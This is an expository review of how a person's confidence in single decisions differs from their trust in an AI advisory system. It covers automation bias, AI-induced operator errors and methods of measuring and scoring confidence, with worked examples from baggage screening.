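# Decision confidence in human-AI interaction: how it differs from trust and what it explains about operator errors

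## What decision confidence is and how it differs from trust

Decision confidence is a person's estimate of the probability that a particular decision they have made is correct. Psychologists and neuroscientists have long studied it, mostly with simple perceptual judgements. It matters for human-AI interaction because many AI systems in high-stakes work only advise, and a person makes the final decision. A radiologist, a pilot or a security officer has to choose, case by case, whether to act on the system's output. Their confidence in their own view and their trust in the system both affect that choice. The two are easily confused, partly because people use the word "confidence" for a decision, for themselves and for a machine.

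Suppose an airport baggage screener looks at an X-ray image of a cabin bag, decides the bag is harmless and puts her certainty at 70%. The screening system then draws a red frame around a dark shape near the zip and displays "prohibited item, 82%". She looks again, changes her mind and sends the bag for a hand search.

### Five quantities in one decision

The 70% is her decision confidence. It applies to one answer about one bag, and on the next bag it may be 95% or 55%.

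A screener's self-confidence is her general belief that she can do the job without help. It can be high even when she is unsure about a particular image, such as one where a laptop and a tangle of cables hide half the bag. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, measured self-confidence among 30 certified screeners and 31 students, who searched X-ray images for guns and knives. Half of each group had an automated aid. Afterwards, everyone rated their confidence in their ability to detect prohibited items on a ten-point scale. The screeners averaged 7.5 and the students 4.4. The study did not measure decision confidence, because each person gave a single rating after 265 images instead of rating how sure they were about each bag.

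Trust is about the system. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that later work still follows, Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The screener is vulnerable because she is held responsible if she misses a knife. Her trust depends on what she knows or assumes about how the system performs across many bags.

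The 82% on the screen is the AI confidence score, the system's estimate of the probability that its output is right. The operator may believe it, discount it or fail to notice it.

Reliance is behaviour. She relied on the system when she changed her answer to match its answer. Many researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, distinguish two kinds of this behaviour. They call it "compliance" when an operator acts on an alarm, and "reliance" when an operator takes the absence of an alarm as a sign that all is well. Here "reliance" covers both.

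Reliance is the easiest of the five to observe, so researchers are tempted to infer trust from it. *Why not both?* (2025) argues against this. Its 112 participants, online workers in the United States, followed the same sequence as the screener. They predicted whether a person earned more than $100,000 a year and stated their confidence, then saw a model's prediction (in three of the four conditions with its probability) and gave a final answer. After each case they also rated how far they had relied on the model and how far they had trusted it. Instead of collecting such ratings, many earlier studies counted how often people agreed with the model or switched to its answer. But a person may follow a model because they have no idea themselves, or agree with it by coincidence. Even this careful study often mislabels the workers' confidence in single predictions as "self-confidence".

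The coincidence problem also affects the evidence on trained screeners. In the experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues, screeners and students reported similar trust in the aid, but the screeners' answers matched its alarms 76% of the time and the students' only 58%. When the aid reported no target, the screeners' answers matched 96% of the time and the students' 88%. These gaps may reflect skill rather than reliance. The screeners were much better at the task, so they would have agreed more often with a mostly correct aid even if they had ignored it, and their detection performance was no better with the aid than without. Among the screeners, trust ratings were also unrelated to agreement with the aid, but that analysis included only 12 screeners, too few to rule out a fairly strong link in either direction.

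### The definition, and what happens when the AI speaks up

Write *E* for the evidence a person holds, *d* for the option they choose and *z* for the option that is in fact correct. Decision confidence in a chosen option *k* is then

P(*z* = *k* | *d* = *k*, *E*),

the probability that the chosen option is correct, given the evidence. Suppose the screener's first look leaves her with a 30% probability that the bag holds a prohibited item and 70% that it does not. She picks the likelier option, "harmless", and her confidence is 70%. Until she commits to an answer, if only in her head, she has a spread of probabilities over what the bag might contain and no decision for the confidence to be about.

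The system's verdict adds to *E*. Suppose that in a test where half the bags held a prohibited item, the system flagged 90% of those bags and 20% of the harmless ones. Out of every 110 flags, 90 were right, which gives the 82% on her screen. A flag is 4.5 times as likely for a bag with a prohibited item as for a harmless bag. Her own odds of a prohibited item were 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying these by 4.5 gives odds of 1.93, or a probability of 66%. She should now answer "prohibited item" with 66% confidence, provided that her mistakes and the system's do not come from the same features of the image.

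So the same bag has produced three different numbers. Her confidence hardly moved, from 70% to 66%, while her decision reversed, and neither figure means much until one knows which answer it goes with. Nor should she simply adopt the system's 82%, because her own look at the bag still counts for something. (That score would also be far too high at a real checkpoint, where prohibited items are rare and most flags from such a system would be false.)

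A screener's trust in the system affects how strongly she treats a flag as evidence. Instead of treating a flag as 4.5 times as likely for a bag with a prohibited item as for one without, a screener with little trust might treat it as only twice as likely. A flag then raises her estimate of the probability that the bag contains a prohibited item from 30% to 46%, so she stays with "harmless" and is 54% confident in that decision. Her trust in the system has changed her decision confidence, but the two are not the same.

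This is how a person ought to reason, but people's actual confidence reports can differ. *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis* (Li and Ma, 2020) showed this with a laboratory task in which participants assigned a dot to one of three coloured groups. Under the definition, a person who gives the three groups probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5% should be as confident as one who gives them 50%, 25% and 25%, since the best option has the same chance of being right. Participants' reports instead followed the gap between the two most probable options, so they were less confident when the second was close to the first. With only two options the difference disappears, because the gap grows with the probability of the chosen option. The definition therefore suits a screener who chooses between "clear" and "reject" better than a doctor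 who weighs several diagnoses.

### Can trust and decision confidence come apart?

Some researchers doubt that trust and decision confidence are sharply distinct. Dechant, Poeller and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the relationship between subjective trust, confidence measurements, and mouse trajectory characteristics*, review a proposal to treat trust as confidence in someone else's decision when one stands to lose by it. In their online experiment, 146 people judged whether tweets were offensive, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 90% or 60% of the time. After every tweet, participants rated their trust in the AI and their confidence in their own decision. Higher trust was weakly associated with less time on the task and a shorter mouse path. Higher confidence showed much the same weak pattern, so researchers could not use these mouse measurements to tell which of the two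 states a person was in.

This also shows that people can rate trust case by case. Decision confidence and trust differ in what is being rated, not simply in how long they last. A decision confidence rating is about the person's own answer, which is right or wrong depending on what that bag contains. When people rate trust, they are judging the system, and whether it deserves their trust depends on how it performs over many bags.

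Some evidence suggests that trust and confidence ratings can change separately. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, an experiment with an automated target recognition system, participants who had learned about the system's tendency to err in one direction trusted it more than participants who had not. Trust did not differ reliably between a version with few false alarms and one with many. Confidence varied with the automation condition and was lowest in the first block of trials without automation. Practice probably explains part of that, since confidence was higher in the second block without automation than in the first.

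If the two can vary independently, there are four combinations. The table gives the screener's likely behaviour when the system contradicts her first answer.

| Trust in the AI | Confidence in her first answer | Likely behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Looks again at the framed area; which answer wins depends on how strong each attitude is |
| High | Low | Adopts the system's verdict, with little protection if it is wrong |
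| Low | High | Keeps her answer, and so also dismisses correct alarms |
| Low | Low | Searches the image again or asks a colleague; under time pressure may follow the system anyway |

Real operators do not always meet these expectations. In *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) reviewed research on automation and found people who reported high trust in a system but then chose to do the task by hand. They also found people with low trust who relied on a poor system, particularly under a heavy workload. Decision confidence might explain some of these cases, but so might workload or perceived risk, and a researcher cannot tell which from a trust rating alone.

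### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of checking the evidence oneself. The term comes from research on pilots in the 1990s and covers two kinds of error. An error of omission happens when the system fails to flag something and the operator misses it too. For example, the screener clears a bag with a knife in it because no red frame appeared. A wrong "no target" message also counts as a missing flag. An error of commission happens when the operator follows wrong advice, for example by rejecting a harmless bag because the system framed a hairbrush.

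*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts the best-known example of a commission error, which involved a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75% of them did so although cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. The paper's example of an omission error is a pilot who relies on the autopilot and fails to correct a drift in altitude because no alert sounds, although the altimeter reading clearly differs from the flight plan. One of the early studies it cites found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

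In both examples, contrary evidence was available to the operator, which Jovchevski and colleagues treat as a requirement for automation bias. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction when nothing in the cockpit contradicts it has made an error but has not shown automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish a weak form, in which the operator never consults the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the operator is aware of it and follows the system anyway. A screener who rejects the bag without looking inside the red frame shows the weak form. If she looks, recognises a hairbrush and still rejects the bag, she shows the strong form. Her decision confidence could be very different in the two cases, though the recorded outcome would be the same.

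Research on current AI still uses this scheme. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies and uses the same pair of errors. It treats automation bias as interchangeable with complacency, the failure to monitor a system closely enough, but notes that researchers disagree about whether the two are distinct.

### Errors that the AI causes

An AI-induced error is a wrong decision that someone makes with AI and would have avoided without it, either by deciding correctly or by not deciding. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of an experienced radar operator who misses a target because the computer did not highlight it, although he would have spotted it unaided. Nobody can observe the same operator seeing the same screen for the first time both with and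 without the computer, so a claim that the AI induced an error always needs a comparison.

The person's own first answer can serve as the baseline. The screener called the bag harmless before the AI's frame appeared. If the bag was harmless, the needless hand search is an AI-induced error, and if it held a knife, the AI corrected her. This comparison identifies individual errors, but it assumes that people judge the case as they would if no advice were coming. Alberdi and colleagues give a reason to doubt this assumption in breast screening, where software marks suspicious areas on X-ray images for expert readers. A reader who might have recalled a borderline patient when working alone may decide against it on the first examination and wait to see what the software marks. The AI has then already influenced the first answer. The comparison is also impossible when the system's output appears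 together with the image, because the person gives no first answer.

The alternative is to compare people who use AI with a matched group that does the same task without it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* made this comparison for software that warns of mistakes in prescriptions. Compared with the group that had no software, prescribing errors fell by 58.8% when the software was correct and rose by 86.6% when it was incorrect. The increase included errors of both omission and commission.

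A matched group also lets researchers count errors that people would have avoided by declining to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked members of the public online about obscure visual details in films, and chose questions that the AI nearly always answered wrongly. In the experiment that recorded confidence, participants without AI and without money at stake answered about 28% of the questions correctly, declined to answer 17% and got 55% wrong. With AI available, participants answered about 10% correctly, declined 1% and got 89% wrong. Wrong answers rose by about 34 percentage points, as correct answers fell by 18 points and "I don't know" responses fell by 16. Mean confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. Participants with AI had little besides their memory to check the advice against,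 so many of their errors were AI-induced but did not fit the stricter definition of automation bias.

Comparing groups yields only the net effect. In breast screening, earlier studies had concluded that the software helped on average or made no difference. Alberdi and colleagues found that it reduced errors by some expert readers on some cases and increased errors by some readers on others. An average effect near zero can therefore occur even when the AI induces many errors, if it corrects an equal number.

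These errors differ from those that the AI merely failed to prevent. If the screener calls a bag harmless, sees the system frame a real knife, dismisses the alarm and clears the bag, the AI did not cause her mistake. It also did not cause her mistake if it failed to flag a knife that she would have missed anyway, although to an observer that looks like an omission error. Records of whether the person and the AI were each right are not enough to tell these cases apart. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* sorts 33,819 X-ray images by whether a security inspector and a detection model had each judged them correctly, with an expert's second review as the standard. Inspectors wrongly cleared 840 bags that the model had rightly rejected, so following the model cannot explain those errors. Inspector and model both wrongly rejected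 another 479. Some of these would be commission errors if the inspectors had been following the model, but the same count could arise if both had independently misjudged a confusing object. The tally has no entry for bags that both wrongly cleared, which is where omission errors would appear.

Researchers disagree about what explains AI-induced errors. Many blame excessive trust in the system. Others look first to the operator's confidence in the decision, and still others doubt that attitudes matter as much as the information people receive and the design of the system that delivers it. The errors alone are not enough to show which view is right. Alberdi and colleagues found that the screening software had harmful effects among readers who said they mistrusted it. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether their participants trusted the AI, found it easier to commit once they had been offered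 an answer, or lost the doubt that would otherwise have made them pause.

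## How decision confidence is measured

The simplest way to measure decision confidence is to ask people how sure they are right after they decide. Researchers also ask people to bet on their answers, let them decline to answer, or infer confidence from response times and brain activity. Each method depends on an assumption about how confidence affects what researchers observe, and that assumption is sometimes wrong.

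### Ratings

A screener who has just called a bag harmless might rate her confidence on a scale from 50%, a guess between two options, to 100%. Many experiments use a scale from 1 to 5 instead. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, note that with percentages a researcher can check whether decisions rated 70% turn out right 70% of the time, whereas a rating of 4 means little outside the experiment. Researchers using either kind of scale assume that people can sense their own uncertainty, report it honestly and use the scale consistently across cases.

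People have to rate their confidence in each decision separately. A single rating at the end, like the one Chavaillaz and colleagues collected, cannot show whether screeners knew which of their answers were doubtful. A questionnaire about how well people monitor their own thinking cannot show this either. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* reports that one such questionnaire gave consistent scores, but that people who rated themselves as better monitors tended to be worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on a reasoning test.

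### Wagers

People have nothing at stake when they rate their confidence, so they may do it carelessly. In post-decision wagering, they answer and then place a high or low bet on being right. The bet is a valid measure of confidence only if nothing else affects it.

*Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* (Fleming and Dolan, 2010) tested whether bets reflect only confidence. Its 13 participants judged whether a briefly shown string of letters was a word, then bet either 50p or a higher amount, which varied between £1 and £10. As the higher amount rose, participants chose it less often after correct answers, although they were just as good at recognising words. The model that fitted their bets best gave losses, on average, 2.7 times the weight of gains. In *‘Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!’*, people bet more after a losing streak, but their confidence ratings did not rise.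 A screener's low bet may therefore reflect uncertainty or simply a dislike of losing money.

Some payment rules make honesty the best policy. *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* used this one for each decision:

points = 100 × [1 − (*c* − *f*)²],

where *f* is the stated confidence and *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone with a 70% chance of being right earns 79 points on average by stating 70%, but only 70 points by claiming certainty. The rule works for people who want to maximise their average winnings. Those who dislike risk have a reason to state something closer to 50%, where the payment is the same whether they are right or wrong.

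Another rule, the lottery method, avoids that problem. The participant holds a ticket that pays out if her answer is right, and names the lowest chance of winning at which she would swap it for a lottery ticket. The experimenter then draws a lottery at random. If its chance of winning is higher than the one she named, she gets the lottery; otherwise she keeps her own ticket. If she believes she is 80% likely to be right but says 60%, she may have to swap her ticket for a lottery with a 70% chance. If she says 90%, she may miss a lottery with an 85% chance. Massoni, Gajdos and Vergnaud (2014), in *Confidence measurement in the light of signal detection theory*, compared both rules with plain ratings among 113 students in Paris, who judged which of two circles held more dots. Confidence reported under the lottery method most closely matched the confidence that a standard model of perception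 predicted from the students' choices.

### The option to decline

People can also show doubt by declining to decide. If they decline the cases they are least sure of, and their doubts are well founded, they should be more accurate on the rest. Two monkeys showed this pattern in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*. They judged which way a field of dots was moving, and on a random half of the trials they could take a smaller, guaranteed reward instead. They took it most often when the motion was weak. When they declined it, they were more accurate than on trials where it wasn't offered.

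In two experiments in Al Dowaji, Xu and colleagues (2025), *The limits of metacognitive control during perceptual decision-making*, people who could skip trials were no more accurate on the ones they answered than people without that option. In the first, volunteers recruited through a Japanese university had 1.5 seconds to decide which of two squares was flashing more often, and could press a key to skip. A group that lost one point for a mistake skipped 4.3% of trials, and a group that lost three skipped 9.0%, so people did respond to risk. In the second, which used coloured dots, 36 participants skipped hard trials more often than easy ones. They also gave fewer correct answers in total, partly because a skipped trial cannot count as correct. Al Dowaji and colleagues suspect that deciding to skip, and pressing the key in time, took effort that the participants needed for the task.

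The method assumes that people decline whenever their confidence falls below some fixed level. But at a checkpoint, that level would depend on the length of the queue, the supervisor's attitude and the consequences of missing a knife. A refusal also doesn't show how far below that level the screener's confidence was.

### Response times and brain activity

People tend to answer quickly when they are sure. *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence* uses a model in which a person accumulates evidence until there is enough to choose, and confidence depends on both the evidence and the time taken. A screener who takes ten seconds to decide has probably been looking at a difficult image and should therefore be less sure. But tiredness or a growing queue can also change her speed.

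Another drawback of response time is that, when an AI gives advice, one laboratory could interpret quick acceptance as high confidence and another could interpret it as high trust. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review that found 30 measures of trust, lists decision time among them, on the reasoning that people who accept advice quickly trust its source.

Brain recordings let researchers follow a decision without interrupting it, but they do not measure confidence directly. Researchers have to find activity that rises and falls with people's confidence ratings or bets, so any flaw in the ratings or bets carries over to the brain measure. They also have to rule out that the activity reflects effort or difficulty instead, including when an AI is misleading the person.

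### Scoring ten decisions

The table shows ten decisions by the baggage screener. For each one, she gave a first answer and a confidence rating, then saw the AI's verdict and gave a final answer. A colleague gave the same ten first answers but rated his confidence differently.

| Bag | First answer | Right? | Her confidence | Colleague's confidence | AI's verdict | Her final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
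| 1 | Reject | Yes | 70% | 90% | Reject | Reject |
| 2 | Clear | Yes | 50% | 90% | Clear | Clear |
| 3 | Clear | No | 70% | 80% | Reject | Reject |
| 4 | Clear | Yes | 70% | 90% | Clear | Clear |
| 5 | Reject | No | 50% | 80% | Clear | Clear |
| 6 | Reject | Yes | 50% | 80% | Clear | Clear |
| 7 | Clear | Yes | 70% | 90% | Clear | Clear |
| 8 | Clear | No | 50% | 90% | Clear | Clear |
| 9 | Clear | Yes | 50% | 90% | Reject | Clear |
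| 10 | Clear | No | 70% | 80% | Reject | Clear |

**Overconfidence** is mean confidence minus accuracy. Both screeners were right on six bags out of ten. Her confidence ratings average 60%, so her overconfidence is zero. His ratings average 86%, which makes him overconfident by 26 percentage points.

**Calibration error** compares confidence with accuracy separately at each rating level:

*C* = (1/*N*) Σ *N*ⱼ (*f*ⱼ − *c̄*ⱼ)²

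Here *N* is the number of decisions, *N*ⱼ the number with rating *f*ⱼ, and *c̄*ⱼ the share of those that were right. She rated five answers 70% and five 50%, and three in each group (60%) were right. Each rating differs from the share of right answers by 0.1, so her calibration error is *C* = (5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.01)/10 = 0.010. Five of the six answers the colleague rated 90% were right, but only one of the four he rated 80% was, so his calibration error is 0.124.

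**The Brier score** is the average squared gap between the confidence in each decision and its outcome:

*B* = (1/*N*) Σ (*f*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ)²

A lower score is better. A right answer rated 70% adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 to the sum, and a wrong answer with the same rating adds 0.7² = 0.49. The screener scores 0.250 and her colleague 0.282. The payment rule with 100 points reverses this score, so a lower score earns more points.

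The screener does better than her colleague on all three measures, yet her ratings contain no information about which answers were right. She was 70% sure of half her right answers and half her wrong ones. Her Brier score would have been the same if she had written 50% beside every bag. If a supervisor wanted to recheck the bags with the lower rating, her list would have five bags and include two of the four mistakes, while her colleague's would have four bags and include three.

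The Brier score hides this because it combines several things. As Fleming and Lau explain, it can be split into

*B* = *c̄*(1 − *c̄*) + *C* − *R*, with *R* = (1/*N*) Σ *N*ⱼ (*c̄*ⱼ − *c̄*)²,

where *c̄* is overall accuracy. The first term depends only on how often the person was right, and is 0.24 for both screeners. *R*, called resolution, is large when accuracy differs a lot between rating levels. Hers is zero. His is 0.082, but his calibration error more than cancels it out.

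**The area under the type 2 ROC curve** measures only the separation between right and wrong decisions, or metacognitive sensitivity. ("Type 1" refers to the judgement about the bag, "type 2" to the judgement about one's own answer.) To draw the curve, a researcher picks a rating as the cut-off for "high confidence", then plots the share of right decisions above it against the share of wrong decisions above it. Each possible cut-off adds a point. The area under the curve has a simple meaning, which Massoni and colleagues spell out. Take one right and one wrong decision at random. The area is the probability that the right one has the higher rating, with ties counting half:

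*A* = P(*f*_right > *f*_wrong) + ½ P(*f*_right = *f*_wrong)

Six right and four wrong decisions make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong decision. In the screener's ratings, the right decision is rated higher in 6 pairs and tied in 12. Each tie counts as half, so *A* = (6 + 6)/24 = 0.50, the value expected from random ratings. In the colleague's ratings, the right decision is rated higher in 15 pairs and tied in 8, so *A* = (15 + 4)/24 = 0.79. A value of 1 would mean that every right decision was rated higher than every wrong one.

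| | Screener | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0 points | 26 points |
| Calibration error | 0.010 | 0.124 |
| Brier score | 0.250 | 0.282 |
| Area under the type 2 ROC curve | 0.50 | 0.79 |

A screener who knows they usually get six bags in ten right can say "60%" every time and be perfectly calibrated without looking at a single image. *Metacognition about the past and future* raises this possibility for people who rate their chances before seeing each case. When an operator receives AI advice, even well-calibrated confidence doesn't help them decide when to overrule it if they are no more confident when right than when wrong.

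### A simulated air-defence task

In *Measuring Decision Accuracy and Confidence of Mock Air Defence Operators*, Adams-White, Wheatcroft and Jump (2018) recruited 60 people at the University of Liverpool, none of whom had experience of naval warfare. Participants watched a simulated radar screen and made 30 decisions about aircraft, with 20 seconds for each and no AI advice. Each decision had three options, and four experienced naval officers had agreed which was best. Participants then rated their confidence from 0 to 5.

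Participants chose the best of three options 45% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, although the paper describes 45% as just below chance. Converted to percentages, their confidence averaged 71% when they were right and 72% when they were wrong. Within each person, confidence and accuracy were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02. Participants were least accurate on the low-stakes decisions, such as a new track appearing on the radar (36% correct, against 53% on the high-stakes ones), but they were no less confident in those decisions.

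The apparent overconfidence of more than 25 points calls for some caution, because a participant who gave a rating of 4 out of 5 did not necessarily expect to be right 80% of the time. The three options were also meant to be reasonably equivalent, so a participant could be confident of having made a sensible choice and still be marked wrong. This may also have weakened the link between confidence and accuracy. The results do not establish how trained officers would perform, since experience might improve both their decisions and their sense of when they are wrong.

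### Meta-d′

The area under the type 2 ROC curve rises when the task gets easier, even if people are no better at judging whether their decisions are correct. Meta-d′ is the usual starting point for correcting this.

It builds on d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of how well a person tells two kinds of case apart. The measure assumes that each bag gives the screener an impression of how suspicious it is. Harmless bags produce a bell-shaped spread of impressions, and bags with a prohibited item produce another, shifted towards more suspicious impressions. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′. A d′ of 0 means the screener is guessing, and 3 means near-perfect discrimination. In the table, the screener first rejected two of the five bags with a prohibited item and one of the five harmless ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6.

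An ideal rater would base confidence on exactly the same evidence as the decision, with none of it lost. For each value of d′, one can calculate how well this rater's confidence would separate right from wrong decisions. Meta-d′ is the value of d′ at which the ideal rater's ratings would separate them as well as the real person's ratings do. If meta-d′ equals d′, the person's ratings are as informative as they could be. If the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.7, then on Fleming and Lau's interpretation, 30% of the evidence behind the decision is missing from the confidence rating.

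*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on data from two-choice laboratory tasks. Meta-d′ alone and the area measure both rose strongly as tasks became easier. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ removed most of that effect, with a slight overcorrection. The measures also need a lot of data. When Rahnev calculated them separately from odd and even trials, the two results correlated at only about 0.42 with 50 trials, but at 0.86 with 100. Even with 400 trials, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ varied a good deal from one day to another, while people's average confidence was very stable. These results cast doubt on Adams-White and colleagues' suggestion that their confidence–accuracy correlation could help select military personnel, because with 30 decisions per person, a low score might be little more than noise.

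### Human and AI guidance compared

*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) used meta-d′ in a study of advice. The 295 participants, members of the public recruited online, judged whether each of 80 faces was a photograph of a real person or a synthetic image. A card beside each face gave a prediction, which one group believed came from a human and the other from an AI. Participants did not know that half the predictions were wrong. They rated their confidence in every judgement from 1 to 5.

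Both groups answered correctly about two-thirds of the time. Mean d′ was 0.94 with human guidance and 0.87 with AI guidance. Mean meta-d′ was 0.09 with human guidance and 0.13 with AI guidance, and the confidence intervals for these two values overlap almost entirely, so there is no sign that the source of the guidance affected meta-d′. Dividing mean meta-d′ by mean d′ gives a ratio of roughly 10% for the human group and 15% for the AI group.

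Pearson and colleagues conclude that participants understood their own capabilities well, because meta-d′ was above zero and accuracy rose with confidence in both groups. That seems generous for ratios this low. When everyone's answers are pooled, accuracy can rise with confidence because the better participants were also more confident overall, even if hardly anyone could tell their own good answers from their bad ones.

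The paper defines a "hit" as a correct answer given with correct guidance, and a "false alarm" as a wrong answer given with wrong guidance. In both cases the person agreed with the card, so d′ here measures how well people told good guidance from bad, not real faces from synthetic ones. The comparison with meta-d′ probably still holds, since an accuracy of 66% would imply a d′ of at least 0.8 under the usual definitions. But the study measured how lay people respond to guidance that looks credible but is wrong half the time, which makes it worthless. Professional operators seldom work with guidance that poor.

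### What trust measures miss

Most research on human-AI interaction has measured trust or reliance instead of confidence. According to the review *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, the most cited questionnaire is a checklist of 12 statements about matters such as a system's reliability and integrity. The review notes that the checklist appears less sensitive than other scales and prone to favourable answers. Even more researchers write their own scale, often a single question about how much the person trusts the system. Filling in a questionnaire interrupts the task, so researchers tend to use one rarely or leave it to the end, when people have to rely on memory.

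Suppose the screener ends her shift by rating her trust in the AI at 5 out of 7. That single rating covers all ten bags, so it cannot explain why she followed the AI on bag 6, where it was wrong, and ignored it on bag 10, where it was right. Pearson and colleagues' questionnaire was even more general because it measured attitudes to AI as a whole. Participants with less negative attitudes had a lower d′ when they believed the guidance came from an AI, but they were not asked how much they trusted that particular guidance.

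Behavioural measures follow the cases more closely. The **agreement rate** is the share of final answers that match the AI's. The screener's is 8 out of 10, but five of her first answers matched the AI's verdict before she had seen it, so she would have scored 5 out of 10 by ignoring the system. The agreement rate can therefore be misleading, as Pearson and colleagues' data show. Half the guidance in their study was wrong, so a person who ignored it would match it on about 40 of the 80 faces, however skilled they were. Participants matched it on 47.6 faces on average. The average was 43.5 for those who said they had not used the guidance and only 49.7 for those who said they had always used it.

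The **switch rate** is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer. The screener disagreed on five bags and switched on three, a rate of 60%. This measure excludes agreement by coincidence, but it requires a first answer, which Pearson and colleagues did not collect. It also counts good and bad switches alike, so the screener's rate includes two switches that corrected her errors (bags 3 and 5) and one that introduced an error (bag 6).

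The switch rate excludes bag 8, which the screener and the AI both cleared even though it contained a prohibited item. The AI's verdict may have stopped her from taking a second look, or it may have made no difference. A second confidence rating might help show which, because a rise from 50% to 90% would suggest that the verdict had settled her doubts. Similarly, she kept her answer on bag 9 but may have become much less sure of it, which the switch rate counts as no influence.

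### Before or after the advice

Whether a confidence rating can explain reliance depends on when the researcher asks for it. The ratings in the table come before the AI's verdict and describe the screener's own reading of the image, so they could help explain why she changed her answer on some bags and not on others. A rating given after the verdict is already affected by it and may refer to a different answer. Someone who is highly confident after following the AI may have been unsure beforehand, so a study with only the later rating, such as Pearson and colleagues', cannot show whether low confidence leads people to rely on AI. The later rating is still the right one for studying whether she would notice a mistake in her final answer.

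A study can collect both ratings, as *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* did, with payment for accuracy each time, but people may anchor the second rating on the first. *Metacognition about the past and future* compared confidence before and after a decision, and to avoid anchoring it left out the later ratings on trials where participants had already given an earlier one. A study of AI advice could instead ask for the first rating on a random half of the cases and check whether the later ratings differ between the two halves.

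Even a confidence rating given at the same moment as the answer can be misleading. In *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience*, people judged the length of lines while payoffs or the frequency of each answer made one option more attractive. The researchers worried that participants might confuse their preference for that option with confidence in it, so in a second experiment they asked for confidence ratings only after the choice.

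### Does asking change the decision?

Asking people how confident they are may prompt them to think again. It could also make them less likely to change their mind when the AI disagrees, if they have just said they are 90% sure. In either case, screeners in the experiment no longer behave like screeners at the checkpoint, who see the image and the AI's frame together and never rate their confidence.

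Some evidence suggests that measuring confidence can interfere with the decisions being studied. Al Dowaji and colleagues let people skip as a way to reveal doubt, but the option became an additional task. In the film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people were less likely to decline to answer in the experiment that asked for confidence, though this may not have been the only difference between the experiments. A clean test would randomly assign people to give ratings or not, then compare the two groups' accuracy, switching and refusals. That comparison would be worth running with trained operators before attributing any of their errors to confidence.

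## The view that trust decides how operators use AI

Operators have to decide how far to depend on modern automation that is often too complicated for them to understand fully and that they rarely have time to check completely. Much human factors research since the 1990s has followed the view that they decide largely on the basis of trust. On this view, operators follow a system when it is wrong if they trust it more than it deserves, and ignore it when it is right if they trust it too little.

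### Experiments in simulated plants

The view goes back to Muir, who suggested that people come to trust machines much as they come to trust each other. Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) traces how Muir adapted theories of personal relationships. In these theories, people expect someone they trust to be competent and responsible. Their trust grows as they find the person predictable, then dependable, and finally worthy of faith.

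In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, Muir and Moray (1996) tested these ideas with a simulated pasteurisation plant, where operators could run a pump automatically or by hand. Operators' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. The more they trusted it, the more they used it instead of running the pump by hand, and the less they monitored it. This drop in monitoring is central to this account of errors, because operators can't catch a mistake when they aren't watching.

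*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) lists two correlations between trust and use from Muir and Moray's work, 0.71 and −0.16, each based on only six participants. Muir and Moray also found that faith mattered most to trust at first, but when Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with 12 male students, dependability predicted trust best throughout.

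Lee and Moray added the operator's self-confidence. John Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, which Moray supervised, describes four experiments with a similar plant and three automatic controllers. In the first, a fault affected trust over several trials instead of all at once. In the second, operators also rated their self-confidence in running the plant by hand. A statistical model combining trust, self-confidence and each operator's personal bias accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in how much operators used the three controllers. The third experiment produced similar results with different faults. In the fourth, operators looked more often at automation they did not trust.

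Those percentages reflect more than trust. Gao and Lee (2006) point out in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* that the model also took account of how much operators had just been using the automation. People tend to stay in whichever mode they are already in, so past use would predict a good deal even if trust had no effect.

### Lee and See's theory

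Lee and See built a general theory from this research, in which trust influences whether an operator relies on a system but does not fully determine it. The operator forms beliefs about the system from its past performance, what she knows about how it works and what its designers meant it to do. These beliefs shape her trust, which shapes her intention to use the system. Her intention also depends on her workload, the risk, the effort of switching the system on and her self-confidence, and she may not have time to act on it.

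People sometimes use a system they distrust or avoid one they trust. These cases do not refute the theory, because workload or risk could explain them. But since a defender can account for any such case this way, the theory is hard to test.

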